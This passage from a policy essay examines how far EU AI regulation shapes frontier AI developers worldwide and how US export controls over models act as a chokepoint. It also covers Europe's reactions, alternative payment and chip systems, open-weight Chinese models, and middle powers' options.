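Better evidence would be a safety measure that a frontier developer applies everywhere and would not have adopted without the EU, but clear examples are hard to find.

Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have aligned themselves with parts of the EU's code of practice to keep their access to the European market, according to Thomson Reuters Foundation findings cited by Hajdari. A developer that follows the code writes a safety framework and assesses a model before releasing it, which may benefit customers everywhere. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published safety frameworks in 2023 and 2024. Developers had also made similar promises in Seoul, and California law now requires published frameworks. The code probably made some of these commitments more detailed, but it is hard to tell how much the companies would have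 done without it.

The summaries of training data are a better test because few developers would volunteer them. Anyone can read a published summary, so the EU's requirement also benefits people in other countries. A Kenyan author, for example, could use one to look for signs that a developer trained on her books. But a summary does not change the model, and many developers were slow to publish anything useful.

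Labels on AI-generated content could also spread beyond the EU. Since August 2026, the Act has required AI-generated images, video and audio to carry marks that software can detect. Marking every image is probably easier than working out which images will reach Europe, so a developer might well do it everywhere. More than 180 organisations have signed a separate code of practice on marking, but we can't tell from the number of signatures whether developers have done so.

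Security may be the strongest candidate for an effect of the EU's market size beyond Europe, because a developer cannot secure its weights only for Europeans. The November questions cover what OpenAI and Anthropic changed after the incidents. Even if both made large changes, they would have had good reasons to do so without the EU, since the incidents harmed other organisations and embarrassed the developers.

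### The long wait for Mythos

The EU's market size did little to speed up European officials' access to Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model. They had been asking for access for months before the company agreed in June 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). In May, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that OpenAI had offered access to a model on its own initiative, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage after four or five meetings, according to a report carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange.

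Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June and offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, that same month, but ENISA got access only about three months after the release (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 10 September 2026). American export controls blocked foreign users for at most 18 days of that time, so they explain only a small part of the wait.

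Three months is a long time to wait for a model that finds software vulnerabilities. While ENISA waited, the first partners could look for weaknesses in their own systems and repair them. If attackers had obtained a similar model during that period, European agencies would have had less time to prepare.

The Commission's new powers would not have fully solved the problem. The Commission can require access to a model to check whether the developer complies with the Act or to investigate systemic risks. ENISA had a different purpose, which was to use Mythos for defence, and its access came from an agreement with Anthropic. A market of 450 million people also gives the EU less leverage over a product that the developer is offering to only a handful of partners.

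### Delays to the Act and pressure from Washington

The EU has meanwhile weakened or postponed some of its own rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus, and the resulting amendment became law in July 2026. It moved the main duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2027. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's blog post, calls the postponed deadline the Act's biggest.

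One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the delay did not directly affect the Commission's powers over developers of general-purpose models. The amendment is therefore weak evidence that the EU is retreating on frontier AI. But it postpones the test of the 2022 forecasts that a Brussels Effect would come mainly from the rules on high-risk uses. For example, some organisations will have to assess a high-risk AI system's effect on people's fundamental rights before using it, but only from 2 December 2027. Until then, companies outside Europe have less reason to build their products around these rules.

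Trade threats are a more direct form of pressure. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative accused the EU of discriminating against American service companies and threatened fees or restrictions on European ones if this continued. The office named nine possible targets, including Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of large models. Stan reports that President Trump threatened tariffs after the EU fined Google in July 2026.

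That fine did not come from the AI Act, and the threat did not stop the Commission from sending its first requests in August. The threat could matter more when the Commission has to decide whether to fine OpenAI or restrict a model. A fine of $390 million would be small compared with the cost of tariffs on European exports. The Commission would then have to weigh the benefit of enforcing the Act against losses for carmakers and other exporters outside the AI industry. Bradford's five conditions mostly concern the regulator and the companies, and leave out what a company's home government might do to protect it.

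### Which of Bradford's conditions hold?

Market size is the EU's clearest source of influence over frontier AI developers. American developers have mostly chosen to sell in Europe, and by early 2026 they were no longer holding back their public releases there. Most of the large ones also signed a voluntary code.

The EU's AI Office has the legal authority that European securities regulators lacked in the early 1990s, but it has few staff. Only 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Lawfare reports that Pour Demain, a policy organisation, judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain also signed the open letter that backed Canada's proposed technology board. The letter's signatories pointed out that the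 most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check those claims, such as how much computing power a company used or how a model performed in tests.

How much the large fines matter depends on the chance of detection. If OpenAI thought it had a 10% chance of paying the full $390 million, the expected cost would be $39 million. Taking that risk might be cheaper than delaying an important model by several weeks. A better-staffed AI Office could raise the expected cost without any change in the law.

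The EU also wants strict rules, at least for models. Its maximum fines are far higher than California's, and its computing-power threshold for supervising models is a tenth of California's. But the EU is not stricter on every point, since SB 53 is clearer about internal use. The 2026 amendment also suggests that there are limits to the costs the EU is willing to impose on companies over high-risk uses.

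Bradford's fourth condition is that the target of the rule cannot move away. This holds for models on sale, but not for internal models unless courts decide that the Act covers them.

Weight security and safety training are non-divisible, meaning a developer cannot practically apply them in one market only, but documents, incident reports, release dates and licences can differ by market. Much of what the Commission has demanded so far is information, which a developer can provide in full without changing the model it gives customers in Brazil.

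## Does using home-government control weaken it?

In June, the American Commerce Department got two models taken offline in an evening with one letter, while the European Commission has spent months asking American developers questions. But foreign customers also learned from the letter that American officials could cut off their access to models. If enough of them switch suppliers or build their own models, the United States will lose some of this power.

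### How networks become a means of coercion

In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) describe how this kind of power arises. Many economic networks grow around a few hubs because newcomers want to join where others already are. Most international banks, for example, send each other payment instructions through SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium. Businesses built these hubs to save money, and governments later found other uses for them.

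A government with legal authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Simmons and Drezner write about market power, which lets a government with a large market keep foreigners away from its own consumers. A government that controls a hub can also keep foreigners away from each other. If a German company pays an Indonesian one in dollars, the payment normally passes through banks in the United States, so American officials can stop it.

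Authority over a hub is of little use without suitable laws and agencies. The EU's tools for financial regulation were fragmented, so it controlled SWIFT only when all its member states agreed on sanctions. On the internet, the American government could collect data from its technology companies, but Farrell and Newman thought it lacked the institutions to make them cut other countries off. The June letter suggests that the government has since found a way to do this, at least for AI, by stretching export law. It may also be able to monitor foreign customers, because American developers' servers process what those customers type.

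Farrell and Newman also give the main reason to use such power sparingly, which is that the more a government exploits a hub, the more others will try to avoid it. They stay only while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. After the United States cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American suppliers, China seems to have reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips. Vladimir Putin said in 2014 that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on". Farrell and Newman consider allies a greater danger to American power than rivals are, because West European governments control some important hubs and could build alternatives to others.

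### Which alternatives did governments build?

Payments are a good test of this argument because the threats are old. Some people already worried that the Kerry Amendment of 1988 would push foreigners to develop alternatives to American clearing, and several governments eventually developed them.

Russia's central bank began building its own messaging system, SPFS, in 2014, when Western politicians were discussing cutting Russia off from SWIFT. It has mostly carried messages between Russian banks. France, Germany and Britain set up INSTEX in 2019 so that European companies could trade with Iran despite renewed American sanctions. It matched exports against imports so money did not have to cross the Iranian border. INSTEX completed one transaction, for medical supplies, and its owners closed it in 2023. Companies with American customers had little reason to risk losing them for the Iranian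 market.

China has been more successful. Its CIPS system, which opened in 2015, clears payments in renminbi and handled about 175 trillion yuan (roughly $24 trillion) in 2024. But CHIPS, the main private system for large dollar payments, clears about $1.8 trillion every working day, which means it handles more in three weeks than CIPS does in a year. The dollar was on one side of about 89% of currency trades in April 2025, much the same as three years earlier, even though Western governments imposed severe sanctions on Russia in between.

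The alternatives have mattered most to countries under sanctions. By 2024, Russian officials said that Russia and China settled more than 90% of their trade in roubles and yuan. The United States therefore lost influence over the countries it had sanctioned but kept most of its influence over others. The gradual decline that Farrell and Newman feared could still happen, because their argument is about the long run and no large group of American allies has yet tried to leave.

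American export controls on chips similarly gave China a strong reason to develop its own, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that share could fall to around 1% by 2028. The controls also slow China's effort by limiting the tools and parts Huawei needs to catch up.

Models are probably easier to abandon than payment systems or chips. A bank gains little from leaving SWIFT unless the banks it deals with leave too, whereas a Polish software firm can change its AI supplier on its own. Farrell and Newman's theory excludes markets with many suppliers and no shared infrastructure. Frontier AI has few suppliers, but its customers do not need to use the same one.

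### How Europe reacted to the June order

On 14 June, two days after the letter, the Commission was still assessing the effects on Europeans but warned that such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to The News International's *EU commission reviews practical impact of Anthropic decision* (2026). The next day Henna Virkkunen called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and urged the EU to move quickly to reduce its dependence on foreign technology, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). The cut-off strengthened the Commission's case for laws it had proposed at the start of June, before the letter, to support European cloud, AI and chip companies.

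Austria went further when its state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, wrote a letter asking Virkkunen to explore the "strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union", offering legal certainty, market access and capital. According to The Express Tribune's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026), he did not explain how this would work and acknowledged that people would doubt it could. Anthropic did not immediately comment. The American government lifted the controls two days after news of the letter broke, which removed the most urgent reason for the proposal.

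European officials also asked Washington to guarantee access to American chips and models. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, writes that this was the main request of Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital policy official, when he visited Washington to sign the EU up to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. Viola signed but got no guarantee, not even an informal one. G7 leaders had discussed a "trusted partners" scheme in June without settling who would get access.

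Reiners thinks Europeans overestimate the danger of a shut-off. He believes officials reacted hastily to a reported weakness in the model, using the only tool they had. A government that wanted to coerce its allies, he says, could find less self-destructive ways than shutting off its most profitable companies' services. He argues that the United States should guarantee access, because fear of a shut-off undermines its goal of having allies build on American technology.

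Reiners may be right about the motive, but a hospital loses its model whether the order was a mistake or a threat. A guarantee would also have to survive changes of policy like those of last summer. An informal assurance would do little. A contract with compensation or an act of Congress would give the government stronger reasons not to cut off access again. Either would keep customers because the government would be giving up part of the control that worries them.

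By autumn, the EU had joined Pax Silica without a promise of access. In July, the Commission had published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, the plan aims to create "structured mechanisms" for secure access to advanced systems. Such a mechanism would still need the developer's consent and, in practice, probably its home government's.

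### Could a developer move to Europe?

A bank can move some of its business without moving many people, because the office or subsidiary that records a trade in its accounts (the booking centre) need not be where the salesperson works. After Britain voted to leave the EU, financial firms moved roughly £1 trillion of assets from London to EU countries but only about 7,000 jobs. The European Central Bank later found that most of the trading desks it examined booked trades in the EU and then passed the risk to another part of the group. It pressed the banks to keep more staff and capital where they booked the business.

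A frontier AI developer would find it much harder to leave the United States, partly because it needs staff, and far more AI researchers and developers live there than in any other country. That advantage may shrink. Lynch (2026) reports in *Inside the AI Index* that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year.

A developer would also need enough computing power. *Compute Forecast*, part of the Europe 2031 scenario project, estimates that Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing power. It expects European AI data centres to have about 2 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, compared with some 30 gigawatts worldwide at the start of that year. Large new data centres take years to build. A developer headquartered in Vienna could keep renting machines in Texas, but American officials could still give orders to the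 company that owned them.

Investors are probably a weaker tie. Private investment in American AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times as much as in China, which ranked second. But investors can easily fund companies abroad, and Microsoft already finances France's Mistral. However, the American government can review a foreign takeover of an American company and block it on national security grounds.

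Export law is the strongest tie because the government can use it to stop the move. Under the June letter, for example, Anthropic would have needed a licence to copy the weights of Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to a data centre in Vienna. Some American rules also cover goods made abroad with American technology, and a European data centre would almost certainly run on American-designed chips. Moving would therefore weaken American control but not end it.

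Government contracts make developers and their home governments depend on each other. A developer that moved abroad would probably lose its classified work, but the government would also lose a supplier. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk while the military was using Claude to support operations in Iran. A government this dependent on a developer has good reason to keep it at home.

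Anthropic could more easily expand in Europe while staying American, and Pröll may have meant only that. European officials would then have more offices and assets to regulate, but the parent company would still have to obey American orders. An AI developer can't escape strict rules as quickly as a bank, which can plausibly threaten to book its trades elsewhere. If the American government overuses its control, it is therefore more likely to drive away the developers' foreign customers than the developers themselves.

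### What open-weight models change

Those customers have an alternative because several Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Neither the US nor the Chinese government can switch off a copy that a company has already downloaded.

An alternative also weakens the American government's threats. A customer that is cut off loses roughly the value of the current service, minus the value of the best replacement, plus the cost of switching. The figures in this table are invented, with the current service valued at 100.

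| Customer | Best replacement | Cost of switching | Loss from a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank that clears payments in dollars | 20 | 10 | 90 |
| Company that uses a model to draft letters | 95 | 5 | 10 |
| Agency that uses a model to find software vulnerabilities | 60 | 5 | 45 |

American leverage therefore depends on how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best American ones, and on whether the customer needs the best. In March 2026, according to Lynch, Anthropic's top model led the best Chinese one by just 2.7% on a performance ranking. That was before Anthropic announced Mythos. The best open-weight models are now Chinese and some months behind the best American models. That lag hardly matters for drafting letters, but it could be a serious problem for an agency trying to find weaknesses before attackers do.

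Chinese models have spread widely. Researchers at MIT and the model-hosting platform Hugging Face found that Chinese models made up about 17% of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. Microsoft estimated in early 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. Both figures predate the June order, so they can't show its effect. Downloads are also an uncertain guide to use, since one company may download a model many times and another may serve thousands of people from a single copy.

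Price probably explains more of this than fear of Washington. Reiners describes the Chinese models as much cheaper to run and expects the independence they offer to add to their appeal in Europe. But switching to them only partly frees customers from the influence of home governments. Customers no longer rely on a service that Washington can withdraw, but Beijing has helped to shape the models that replace it. They also still need chips, mostly of American design, and depend on a Chinese company's willingness to publish the next version.

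### Can other countries build their own?

Countries without a frontier developer could also try to depend less on both the United States and China. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that none of them can match either country at every stage, from chips to applications. It recommends that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others share the expensive parts, such as large training runs and data centres, and build their own applications on top.

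Europe's planned spending on AI is small compared with that of American companies. Five American companies may spend more than $700 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026. In July the European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories", with up to €10 billion of public money and a hoped-for €20 billion from private investors. The total of €30 billion, about $35 billion, is a twentieth of what the five companies may spend in one year. Brookings estimates that a credible joint effort, even one limited to industrial uses and robotics, would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national programmes could plausibly provide tens of billions. Joint EU borrowing could fill some of the gap, but changes to the EU's budget and revenue need unanimous agreement.

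Europe 2031 projects that, on current plans, Europe would have about 21 of the world's 373 gigawatts of AI computing capacity in 2031, a little over 5%. To reach 15%, it would need about 56 gigawatts, and the extra 35 gigawatts are more than the whole world had at the start of 2026.

Building a capable model is more realistic than building the best one. South Korean developers added four models to Epoch AI's list of notable models in the first half of 2026, although Brookings judges that Korean models are not yet as good as the best American and Chinese ones. In Japan, 44 companies and organisations have invested in Noetra, which is developing models for robots and factories. But Noetra plans to train them on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the project depends on American export policy. Free Chinese models also make it harder to justify the cost of building another general-purpose model.

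Brookings therefore suggests concentrating on hospitals, power grids, railways and other services where buyers care who operates the system, and using public purchasing to guarantee demand. This could keep essential services running if a foreign government cut off access to a frontier model, though it would not produce one. Segal is more doubtful that these countries can become independent, because if advanced models speed up AI research, the leaders may pull so far ahead that no one else can catch up.

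### Trading on lithography machines and chips

Some countries already control technology that American developers need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC in Taiwan uses to print the most advanced chips. South Korea is a major supplier of the memory used with those chips. In Farrell and Newman's terms, these are chokepoints at least as narrow as any American AI company.

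Threatening to cut off a key supply can work. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earth minerals, which many industries need, and the United States later lifted some of its own restrictions, including those on chip-design software. Farrell writes in *The Weaponized World Economy* that the United States was discovering what it is like to be treated as it has treated others.

The Netherlands would find this harder. ASML's most important customers are in Taiwan and South Korea, so refusing to sell them machines would hurt friendly countries before it hurt OpenAI. Existing machines would keep working for years, although they need maintenance. ASML also uses American parts, which gives Washington influence over what it sells. Taiwan could do faster damage by withholding chips, but it relies on the United States for its defence. Brookings advises against using these positions as threats and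 prefers to treat mutual dependence as a reason for both sides to show restraint.

The EU's entry into Pax Silica is a more modest example. France dropped its objections after receiving informal guarantees that membership would not require the EU to copy American chip export controls, for example on ASML's machines. Europe's place in the supply chain may have helped it keep control of its own export policy, but did not secure it access to American models.

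### What does alignment buy?

A country could instead accept American terms in return for access. The American AI Exports Program, which the White House announced in 2025, will offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data centres, models and applications. Selected groups of companies can get government financing and easier export licences. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) explains that at least 51% of a package's hardware value should be American and that the models should come from American-controlled companies. Packages may not include Chinese open-weight models. The Commerce Department can let a foreign "national champion" supply the model in its own country, so Mistral could do this in France.

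For a country that cannot afford its own data centres, this package may be the cheapest option. The department had received 78 applications by July but has not published clear criteria for choosing among them. GPPi doubts that companies that already sell well abroad need the help. A buyer would also become more dependent on the United States, and the package excludes the most obvious replacement for the model if Washington withdrew it.

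Alignment can also limit which other initiatives a country joins. Brookings cites a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, under which countries in Pax Silica could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target was a Chinese-led AI organisation, but the wording could also cover a joint project between Europe, Japan and South Korea. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

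Aligning with the United States has not reliably protected countries' access either. Japan and South Korea had already joined Pax Silica when the June order cut off their citizens along with everyone else's. Afterwards, they had less reason to believe that following American wishes would secure their access.

The conditions so far mostly concern whose technology a country buys and which groups it joins. The United States could instead promise lasting access to countries that protect model weights or require safeguards against misuse. That promise would also give them less reason to look for another supplier. Some governments might welcome this. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026) that trusted partners should take part in the process so that they apply "similar standards" instead of having controls imposed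 on them.
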